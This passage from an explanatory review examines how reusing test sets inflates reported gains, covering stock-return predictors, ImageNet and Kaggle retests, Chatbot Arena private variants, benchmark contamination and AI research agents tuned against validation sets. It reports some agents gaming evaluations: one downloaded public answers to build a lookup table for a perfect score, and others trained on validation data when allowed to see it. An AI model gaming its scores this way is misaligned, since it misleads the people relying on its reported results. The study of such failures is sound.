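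Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real but that traders competed the returns away. Their data can't show this directly because the papers came out between 1973 and 2016, so some of the later returns belong to the original samples and some of the earlier ones came after publication. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns against inferring competition from falling returns, since changes in risk, trading costs or chance can produce the same decline. McLean and Pontiff's comparison of returns before and after publication is still the stronger evidence for competition.

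### A protocol for backtesting

Rob Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz turned this experience into a checklist in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2019). It has seven parts:

- **Motivation.** Write down an economic reason for the strategy before testing it. An explanation invented afterwards doesn't count, because people can find one for almost any result.
- **Multiple testing.** Record every model and variable tried, including combinations. This is the count that the deflated Sharpe ratio needs.
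- **Data.** Choose the sample, the treatment of outliers and any transformations in advance, and check that small changes to them don't overturn the result.
- **Cross-validation.** Don't return to the model after seeing the held-out result, and include realistic trading costs. Only live trading is a true test on unseen data.
- **Changing conditions.** Allow for shifts in the market and for other traders crowding into the strategy. Resist adjusting the model once it is live.
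- **Complexity.** Use the simplest model that works and try to understand why it makes its predictions.
- **Research culture.** Reward careful work whether or not it finds a winning strategy. If researchers are paid only for successes, they will keep searching until they have one.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu also count only future data as a true test. But collecting it can take years, so they prefer a stricter statistical threshold that a researcher can apply immediately.

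The protocol is a set of reasoned recommendations, and Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz don't measure whether teams that follow it see smaller drops in performance on later data. Some of it is also hard to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a team kept a log but not whether the economic reason for a strategy came before the first backtest.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

The luck formula applies directly to forecasters, but Chen and Zimmermann's low estimate doesn't, because forecasting teams have much less data. Published predictors typically rest on decades of returns, so noise is small compared with the real differences between them. On 200 independent questions, chance alone spreads the Brier scores of 50 equally good prompts by about 0.0033. If the prompts' true accuracy varies by 0.002, luck accounts for about 73% of the winner's lead over the average prompt. On 1,900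 questions, it accounts for about 22%.

Launch timing also matters for forecasters, as it did when Osprey went live after a calm spring. Liu's comparison with similar strategies suggests partly correcting for this by tracking Osprey's lead over a fixed rival system on the same questions instead of its raw Brier score. This removes the effect of changes in difficulty that affect both systems equally, but not the effect of a habit that only Osprey has, such as favouring "no change".

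Competition among traders reduces a strategy's later returns, but it mostly doesn't affect forecasting. When traders read about an underpriced share, they buy it and the price rises, whereas publishing a good prompt for predicting an election doesn't make the election harder to predict. The 32 percentage points that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication therefore have no counterpart on most forecasting questions, and neither their 58% nor the banks' 73% is a sensible guess at how much selection inflates a forecaster's score.

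However, a research agent that designs trading rules faces the same competition as any other trader. So does a forecaster that its developers judge by its profits on a prediction market, because prices there will come to reflect its forecasts once enough people use it. In a tournament, rivals can copy a forecaster's published prompt and eliminate its lead, even if its Brier score doesn't get worse.

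AI forecasters also decline slowly as their training data age. Chen and Zimmermann's argument about timing could help separate this decline from selection inflation. The drop caused by selection should appear in full on the first batch of new questions, while the effect of ageing builds up over months. A team could freeze its winning prompt and model, score them on each month's new questions, and compare the initial drop with the later drift. Any inflation from leakage would also disappear on the first batch, so the team would have to rule out leakage before attributing the initial drop to selection.

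## What happened when reused AI benchmarks were run with fresh questions

Tests of image classifiers avoid one complication of the trading record, because publishing a better classifier doesn't change the photographs. Researchers published hundreds of results on the same few image tests over about a decade. In the worst case, theory allows that much adaptive reuse to inflate scores greatly. When researchers ran the old classifiers on new images, accuracy fell sharply, but reuse seems to have caused little of the drop.

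### Rebuilding two image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and gave the labellers the original instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of existing classifiers on the old and new sets.

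| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

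Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance variation in the new samples is only about one point either way, so the cause had to be either inflated original scores or harder new images. (Most of these classifiers learned from the benchmark's own training set, so leaked answers were less of a worry than they are for language models.)

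To tell the two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers. The newer ones lost less accuracy on the new images. Each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had more years of published scores to learn from.

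That pattern is partly a ceiling effect, since a classifier's scores on two tests can't differ much when both are near 100%. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and accuracy maps to a point on a bell curve. On that scale, the best and worst CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. So the newer classifiers were not much more robust than the old ones, but there is no sign that they were more overfitted.

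There is also direct evidence that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues asked several workers whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, then used the answers to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. In the version closest to the original, workers accepted the images 73% of the time on average, and classifiers lost 11.8 points of accuracy. They lost 3.2 points in a version with 85% acceptance and gained 2.1 in one with 93%. Changing how the images were selected thus moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though reuse of the old test was the same for all three versions.

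Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which their comparison would miss. The study is also too coarse to detect the inflation that ordinarily comes from picking the highest scorer. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good, independent classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 original test images would inflate the winning score by only about 0.6 points, too little to detect within an 11-point drop.

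### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers for both parts but see only their public scores until the end, when the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder, and leaked answers should help equally on both. A consistent gap between the two scores therefore points to reuse of the public part. As *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, the public leaderboard shows each competitor's highest public score, so it always includes some selection.

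Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 of these competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looking most closely at 34 that were scored by simple accuracy. In nearly all of them, private accuracy closely followed public accuracy, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. They then examined the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, since these were the most likely to be overfitted. Two of the four showed hardly any gap between public and private accuracy. In the other two the gap was about one percentage point, but the public score was higher in only one of them.

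A stricter test did find some signs of overfitting. In those four competitions, the top submissions had more gaps too large to be chance than the teams' first submissions did. But with 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap can be too large to be chance.

Five of the 34 competitions had much larger average gaps. In one, the organizers hadn't split the data at random. Another had only 90 public examples, and two had only 209 and 100 private ones. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

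Persistent tuning can still lead to overfitting on a larger test. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which produced a sharp peak in the score on the public data that did not appear on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, reports that submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboards, so it scores agents against the private ones.

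A private test set can reveal overfitting only if it is large enough. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, had 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The system that ranked first on the public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private ones, depending on the measure. Overfitting may explain the drop, but with only 45 queries it could easily be chance.

### Why reuse did so little harm

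One explanation is that competing systems make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 62%. All 66 classified the same 28% of images correctly and another 5% incorrectly, so those images can't separate a lucky classifier from the rest.

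Mania and colleagues calculated how many classifiers a team could test on ImageNet and still be 95% confident that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. The standard calculation gives about 257,000. Accounting for how similar the classifiers' predictions are raises this roughly fourfold. If they also assume that all classifiers get the easy images right and err independently on the rest, the number reaches 100 million. These counts apply to a fixed list of classifiers, but an adaptive search can easily have that many possible branches.

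The effect on selection inflation is smaller. For classifiers with 76% accuracy, agreement on 85% of images implies a correlation of about 0.59 between their errors. Under the earlier formula for similar trials, the score of the best of many equally good classifiers would then be inflated by about 64% as much as if their errors were independent.

A reused test set is also harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers. In the coin-flip attack on a leaderboard, a wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer, but a wrong guess among 1,000 classes rules out only one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

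They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started with a good classifier and chose only between its two most likely answers for each image, which made the task nearly a yes-or-no one. After 5,000 submissions, it had inflated accuracy by about 3 points. The coin-flip attack would gain about 7 points with as many submissions on 50,000 yes-or-no questions.

Developers may also protect themselves by responding only to clear improvements, as the Ladder does. However, the attacks by Allouah and Duchi show that this protection is limited. Experiments with AI research agents have tested the related idea that a successful search needs very little information from the test data.

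### New questions for language models

Language models are trained on much of the web, including pages that contain the questions and answers of popular benchmarks. A model that scores lower on new questions may therefore have memorized the old answers, even if its developers never used the benchmark to choose between versions.

The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that researchers at Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and published in 2024. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. Those models are now out of date, and the comparison couldn't measure how much their developers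 had gained by picking versions with high GSM8K scores.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies the same approach to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It uses new questions, which were accepted as a substitute for the originals only if four statistical tests found no sign that the two sets differed. It reports inflated scores on the original questions among twenty models. The four tests make it less likely than it was for ImageNet that the new questions were harder, although they don't rule that out. The main remaining difference is that the original set was public, and leaked answers and repeated tuning can both inflate scores on a public test set.

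Dated coding benchmarks keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, and SWE-rebench collects recent repair tasks from public software projects. A developer can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended, so it can't have memorized the answers, but this doesn't remove selection inflation. A model's score may also fall because the new problems are harder. Comparing several models on the same months helps separate this effect from memorization, because harder problems should lower all their scores, while memorization should make each model's score fall after its own training cutoff.

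Neither comparison isolates the effect of selection. To do that, a developer would need to choose a version using some of the recent problems and score it on others from the same months, as Kaggle does with its private examples.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Nobody can memorize the votes in advance, but a company can test several variants and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models. It also identified ten from Google and seven from Amazon.

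With n votes against equally good opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the best would have scored about 13 points too high by luck. A 13-point lead over an opponent corresponds to winning 52% of votes, so the effect is small, though it can change a model's rank.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference is well within the noise, as the site's operators pointed out. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

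The larger estimates in the dispute come from simulations of variants that truly differ. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 such variants, though a summary elsewhere in their paper gives an inconsistent figure of 100 points for ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combines finding a variant that is really better, which is what a benchmark is for, with finding one that was lucky.

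The operators are right about this distinction. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the standard deviation is 20 points for the variants' true scores and 6.3 for the noise, so luck accounts for only about 9% of the winner's lead over the average variant. Most of the gain in the simulations is real improvement and wouldn't disappear with new votes. Singh and colleagues' complaint about the competition itself is still fair, because a company that can test 27 variants is more likely to find a good one than a company that submits one.

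LMArena also argues that the luck soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release. But pooling those votes with the 3,000 that helped to choose the winner would still leave about 8 of the original 13 points of inflation. Using only votes from after the release would remove the inflation at once.

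Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that the operators' first replies did not address the main problem, which is that companies can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The site, now called Arena, still allows several. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, companies receive the results privately, and a released model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

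New questions can also resemble the old ones closely enough for developers to adapt to them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The latter scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on the live site.

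### Whether forecasters can expect the same

Forecasting teams have much less protection against overfitting to a reused test than ImageNet's developers had. With 50,000 images and the similarity between classifiers that Mania and colleagues measured, picking the best of 50 equally good classifiers would raise measured accuracy by about 0.3 points. The accuracies of the convolutional classifiers that followed AlexNet spanned about 14 points, so luck could hardly change their overall order. On 200 independent forecasting questions, picking the best of 50 prompts raises the apparent gain by about 0.007 in Brier score, which is most of a lead worth advertising (0.010).

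Even on ImageNet, model rankings were less stable where scores were close. NASNet scored 0.4 points below PNASNet on the original images, but on the new images it rose from fourth to first while PNASNet fell to third. Forecasting teams usually have to choose between systems with similarly small gaps.

Forecasting test sets resemble the Kaggle outliers more than the competitions with reassuring results. If any two brain recordings from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 recordings would carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. Forecasting questions about a few elections and central banks are also correlated, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Most sets of forecasting questions are also far smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

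Similarity between prompts doesn't make up for this, because the estimate of 0.007 already allows for it. Most forecasting questions also have only two possible answers, and Feldman and colleagues found the least protection in that case.

Teams can't easily repeat the image experiments on forecasters either. They could write new questions about the spring of 2026, but they would already know what happened, and the questions would concern many of the same events. A random split like Kaggle's would put questions about the same election in both the public and private parts. A prompt that happened to lean towards the winner would do well on both, so its two scores would be close even though much of its success was luck. Keeping all the questions about one event in the same part would reveal some of that luck, but not the advantage of a prompt that favours "no change", because both parts would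 come from the same calm spring.

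## Experiments with AI research agents that search against a validation set

Experimenters can run an AI research agent many times on the same problem, wiping its memory between runs and holding out an unseen test set. They can also change one condition, such as the size of the validation set, while keeping everything else the same. In some of these experiments the agents barely overfitted, and in others nearly all of their apparent progress was luck.

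### Validation gain and test gain

The agent uses each attempt's validation score to decide what to try next. The experimenters also score its attempts on the test set, without telling the agent.

Overfitting can be measured as the final validation score minus the final test score, but a small validation set can be unusually easy from the start. A second measure, the validation gain minus the test gain, accounts for this initial difference. Suppose the starting program gets 65% of the validation examples and 60% of the test examples right, and the search raises these scores to 80% and 70%. The final gap is ten points, but five of those points were there before the search. The validation gain is 15 points and the test gain is ten, so validation overstated the gain by five points. Hu and Tang (2026) use both measures and distinguish between them in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement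 Loops*.

Edan Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent loses by choosing its final answer by validation score, using MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is an upper limit on the loss, because the attempt with the highest test score is partly lucky too.

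### Noise from inconsistent scoring

The test results of earlier MLE-bench agents peaked and then got worse as the search continued. Researchers had attributed this to overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scoring. Those agents evaluated their own work, and each attempt could split the data differently, so an attempt could win because its split was easy. Some won because of bugs. If an attempt's faulty code reports a perfect score, progress stops because no correctly scored attempt can beat it.

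The new agent, AIRA2, leaves the scoring to a separate program. Before the search begins, the experimenters divide the labelled data once and use the same division for every attempt:

- The agent trains on 80% of the data.
- The program scores each attempt on another 10%. The agent sees the score but not the answers.
- The program uses the last 10% only to choose the final answer, after the search has ended.

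Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this with self-scoring on 30 competitions, running each three times. The results are average percentile ranks among the human competitors, with standard errors of about four points:

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, consistent scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the 10% of the data that guided the search. If they had, choosing the final answer on that data should have worked noticeably worse than choosing it on the untouched 10%. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving for 72 hours either way. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the earlier decline, though they expect true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

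Noise of this kind still inflates the selected attempt's score. Consistent scoring reduces the inflation because attempts scored on the same examples have much of their random error in common. The comparison changed several things at once (who did the scoring, whether the split was fixed and whether the agent could see the answers), so it can't show how much each contributed.

Hiding the answers doesn't help if they are also on the web. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of these. On a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the public answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. Comparing validation and test scores would not have exposed this, since a leaked answer key can work equally well on both.

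In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the gap across a wider range of agents. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 attempts per run. They expressed each improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The agents' average test improvements were between 0.13 and 0.19, and their average gaps between validation and test improvement were between 0.025 and 0.045.

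These gaps are absolute values, so a run that improved more on the test than on validation also counts as having a gap. The averages would be above zero even if no agent had overfitted, and they are best read as upper limits on the average overstatement. Runs with larger gaps didn't have significantly smaller test improvements.

### Forecasting programs and the weekly cycle

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) recorded the direction of the gap in *TS-RSI*, a study of time-series forecasting. They developed their method on four of 12 datasets, which covered subjects such as traffic, electricity and weather, and held out the other eight. A language model wrote a forecasting program for each dataset, and the researchers used the quantities the program computed to correct a simple baseline that combined a repeating cycle with a linear forecast. Before each of nine experiments, they wrote down the method,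 the datasets and the criteria for success.

The first program lowered the baseline's error by 14% to 27% on three held-out traffic datasets and raised it by at most 1% on any of the other five. The model then saw validation results and revised its program, producing two rewrites in each of three rounds. This produced a rewrite that scored better on validation for seven of the eight datasets. For five of those seven, the improvement was smaller on the test data than on validation, and the median shortfall was one percentage point.

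An overstatement of one point is small, but the real improvement was also small. Miao and colleagues tried five ways of using more model calls, and none lowered the median test error by more than 0.4%. When they extended the rewriting to ten rounds on three datasets, the validation gains were 2.4%, 1.3% and 0.2%, and the corresponding test gains were 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.8%.

The evidence for overstatement is not strong on its own, since five or more heads in seven coin flips happens 23% of the time. Of the 44 working programs that the loop proposed, 30 did better on validation than on test, but results for programs on the same dataset are not independent. The test period also comes after the validation period, so changing conditions can make test results worse even without selection. During development, one correction reduced validation error by 6% on a dataset but increased test error by 46%,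 because the data had drifted. Validation was still a good guide to which programs were better, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between validation and test results.

A much simpler method explained the gain on the traffic data. The baseline used a daily cycle, although weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, and every program the language model wrote included a weekly pattern. Miao and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses no language model. It fits the baseline once with a daily cycle and once with a weekly one, then keeps the version with the lower validation error.

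| Held-out traffic dataset | Change in error: language model's first program | Change in error: daily-or-weekly rule |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | −13.7% | −16.4% |
| PEMS07 | −26.8% | −42.5% |
| PEMS08 | −18.3% | −28.5% |

They had decided in advance that the weekly cycle would count as the explanation unless the program's median error was at least 1% lower than the rule's. The program's error was 0.1% higher, so the weekly cycle counted as the explanation. The program kept a clear advantage only on solar power data, where its error was 5.8% lower.

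The traffic gain held up on test data, so it was real and not a result of selection inflation. Only a comparison with a simple alternative can show whether the search was needed to find it.

Miao and colleagues disclose that they reused their own held-out data. All nine experiments used the same eight datasets, and the researchers designed each experiment after the first with earlier results in mind. They thought of the daily-or-weekly rule after seeing where the language model's program had helped. In another experiment, a language model searched for the best of six cycle lengths. The researchers already knew the test error of all six lengths when they wrote the success criteria for that experiment.

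Writing down the criteria prevents researchers from changing them to fit a result, but earlier results can still influence which experiment they run next. The possible sequences of experiments therefore branch with each result, as possible prompts do when a team adapts them to earlier scores. The plans were also not in an external registry. Miao and colleagues typed the timestamps by hand, and three are up to eight minutes later than the experiment's first call to a language model.

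### How much luck a small validation set lets in

Hu and Tang studied how the size of the validation set affects the overstatement of performance. In their loop, a language model reads its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A greedy loop scores all four on the validation set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. It repeats this for 20 rounds with the same validation examples. Hu and Tang set aside 600 other examples for testing. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' requests (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

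Their statistical model separates real differences from luck. Suppose the true effects of the four rewrites vary with standard deviation s, and the luck that differs between them has standard deviation e. The measured effects then have standard deviation √(s² + e²), and the best of four should be about 1.03 standard deviations above the average. Luck accounts for e²/(s² + e²) of that lead, so the expected overstatement in one round is

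1.03 × e² / √(s² + e²)

For example, suppose s is four percentage points and e² is 0.05 divided by the number of validation examples, which is typical of the rewrites in these experiments. The formula then gives an overstatement of 4.7 points with 16 examples, 0.5 points with 256, and 0.03 points with 5,000.

Keeping only apparent improvements makes matters worse when most changes are harmful, as they were here. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by five points and measurement error has a standard deviation of five points. The rewrite then has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the loop keeps it and records an average gain of 2.6 points, although accuracy has fallen by five.

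The formula assumes new validation examples in every round. When the loop reuses them, an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score and is harder to replace. If its score is eight points too high, a rewrite that is truly five points better but doesn't share the luck will look three points worse. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it. With 16 examples, changes accepted after an earlier one overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh examples. But they did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

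The main experiment, planned in advance, used eight random seeds per condition. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than test accuracy with 16 validation examples, and one to five points higher with 256. The larger validation set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points on the test, compared with 13.7 using the smaller set. It made no clear difference on the mathematics problems, where no version of the loop gained much.

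Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite:

- **Significance test.** Accept the best rewrite only if it beats the current instruction on enough of the examples where they disagree.
- **Select, then confirm.** Choose the best rewrite on half of the examples, and accept it only if it also wins on the other half.
- **Bayesian rule.** Shrink each measured gain towards the average effect of rewrites in a pilot run, and accept the best one only if its gain is still positive.

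None of them beat the greedy loop over a whole run. With 16 examples, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, although both differences could be chance. The significance test gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC with the two models. With so few examples, a rule that is strict enough to stop lucky changes also stops most of the good ones. (Strictness cost almost nothing in the forest-classification searches where Sun and colleagues tested REUSE, so the price depends on the problem.)

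The most misleading results came from searches that began with a good instruction, when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang ran their own loop with a newer model, and also GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on their failures. The table shows gains in percentage points:

| Search from a good starting point | 16 examples: validation gain | 16 examples: test gain | 256 examples: validation gain | 256 examples: test gain |
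|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Their loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A small validation set can overstate a prompt's improvement without making the final prompt worse. Starting from a simple prompt on TREC, GEPA raised its test score by about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation examples. The smaller set did as well because checking each prompt used less of the budget, which left more for trying new ones. With 16 examples, however, the validation score rose by 38.8 points.

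A modest set of fresh examples corrects the reported gain but does not fix the search itself. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 examples that the loop had never used for selection, which added a tenth to the cost of a 16-example loop. This removed the average bias in the measured gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many real gains, and measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred examples.

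### A search that fitted six models

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case involving AI agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Because testing these agents is expensive, the researchers wanted to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and asked it to find a good way to choose the 32 tasks and predict the full score from them.

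To score each method, the researchers fitted it to five of the six models and measured its error on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The coding agent saw this validation error and revised its method. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 percentage points to 4.00.

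The agent kept revising its method to suit the same six models, so it could overfit to them even though each validation check predicted a model that the method had not been fitted to. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so it isn't surprising that a search could find a set that suited all six models almost perfectly. Removing almost all of the validation error brought no improvement on the test. With only one model in the test, though, the rise in error from 3.90 to 4.00 doesn't show that the method got worse.

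### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues ran the most reassuring experiments, in which they gave research agents much larger validation sets. Their eight tasks included classifying images and census records, training a language model and generating images. Seven of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the one for language modelling had five million tokens (words or parts of words).

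They wanted to know whether a successful strategy depends on details of the validation data. If it does, a short description shouldn't be enough to pass the success on. Their compression test has three steps:

1. An agent searches for a good model, seeing the validation score of each attempt.
2. Another agent reads the record of the search and summarizes the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens.
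3. A fresh agent receives the summary and the training data, but no validation data, code or record of the search. It trains a model from these alone.

The summaries use a dense shorthand for choices such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Bertran and colleagues tested 41 points at which the searching agent had reached a new best score. At 38 of them, the fresh agent's validation result was better than the original or within 5% of it. The three failures were on image classification, where the summaries left out necessary details. Without a summary, a fresh agent did only about as well as the first attempt in the original search, so the summaries contained useful information.

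The agents needed little information from the validation set to find these strategies. Agents with one-bit feedback (whether each attempt had beaten the best so far) matched or slightly beat those that saw full scores on held-out data from all eight tasks. The improvements that mattered were apparently large enough to detect without exact scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

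However, one-bit feedback doesn't make a small validation set safe. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the model learned from the validation set only which rewrite, if any, the loop had kept, which is at most 2.3 bits per round. Loops with 16 validation examples still overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points. Over 20 rounds, the description-length theorem limits the error to about six points with 5,000 independent examples, but with 16 the limit is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

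### When agents could see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the agents open the validation data and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximize the validation score. They also shrank the validation set on five tasks, in one image task from 5,000 examples to 200, and added wrong labels on two of the five. The agents soon found that training on the validation examples was the surest way to raise the score.

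Overfitting was severe at 38 of 102 points in these searches, where the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. In the compression test, the researchers gave fresh agents summaries of up to 128 tokens and checked whether they could come within 5% of the validation result. The fresh agents failed at all 38 of these points and at six of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

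This kind of overfitting was easy to catch because an agent without validation data can't train on it, regardless of what the summary contains. The 5% and 10% thresholds are also too coarse to detect the one-point overstatement in the time-series study or the 0.01 differences in Brier score that matter to forecasting teams.

Brevity also offers forecasters less protection because a short rule can easily fit one unusual stretch of history, even though it is unlikely to fit thousands of independent examples by luck. The instruction "favour no change" takes only a few tokens, and a fresh system that followed it would reproduce Osprey's good results from the calm spring. The instruction would therefore pass the compression test but still fail in the autumn.

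### Why the results differ

The conditions of the experiments account for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Validation data | What the search could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | 5,000 to 50,000 examples (classification tasks) | Whether each attempt set a record | Gap of at most 1.9 points |
| Miao and colleagues | The period before the test | Validation results and diagnostics | Median shortfall of 1 percentage point |
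| Hu and Tang | 256 examples | Which rewrite won | Gap of 1 to 5 points |
| Hu and Tang | 16 examples | Which rewrite won | Gap of 13 to 20 points |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Six models | All six models' results | Validation error almost gone, test error unchanged |
| Bertran and colleagues, induced overfitting | As few as 200 examples | The validation examples themselves | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 points |

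The size of the validation set is the best-supported explanation, because Hu and Tang varied it while keeping the task, model and source of feedback the same. Extra noise, such as the inconsistent scoring when AIRA2's agents judged their own work, has the same effect as a smaller set.

Noise also matters more when the real improvements are small. Early in a search, one change can add ten points, and noise will rarely hide it. Near the end, the remaining changes may be worth a point or less, so the same amount of noise can determine which one is selected. That is why Hu and Tang's searches from good starting points could show validation gains of 12 to 25 points with almost no real improvement.

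An agent with access to the validation data can overfit in a different way, by copying the answers instead of benefiting from lucky scores. A larger validation set doesn't prevent this. On three of Bertran and colleagues' tasks, the validation set stayed at full size and only the agents' access and instructions changed, and the agents also trained on the validation data in these tasks. Because access and instructions changed together, the experiment doesn't show whether agents with neutral instructions would have done the same.

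A forecasting team with 200 past questions has more data than Hu and Tang's smallest loops, but it is looking for much smaller improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 examples, luck accounted for 49% to 99% of the winning rewrite's lead over the average rewrite. The earlier estimate of 73% for the best of 50 forecasting prompts on 200 questions falls within that range.

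## Experiments with AI trading agents whose attempts were all counted

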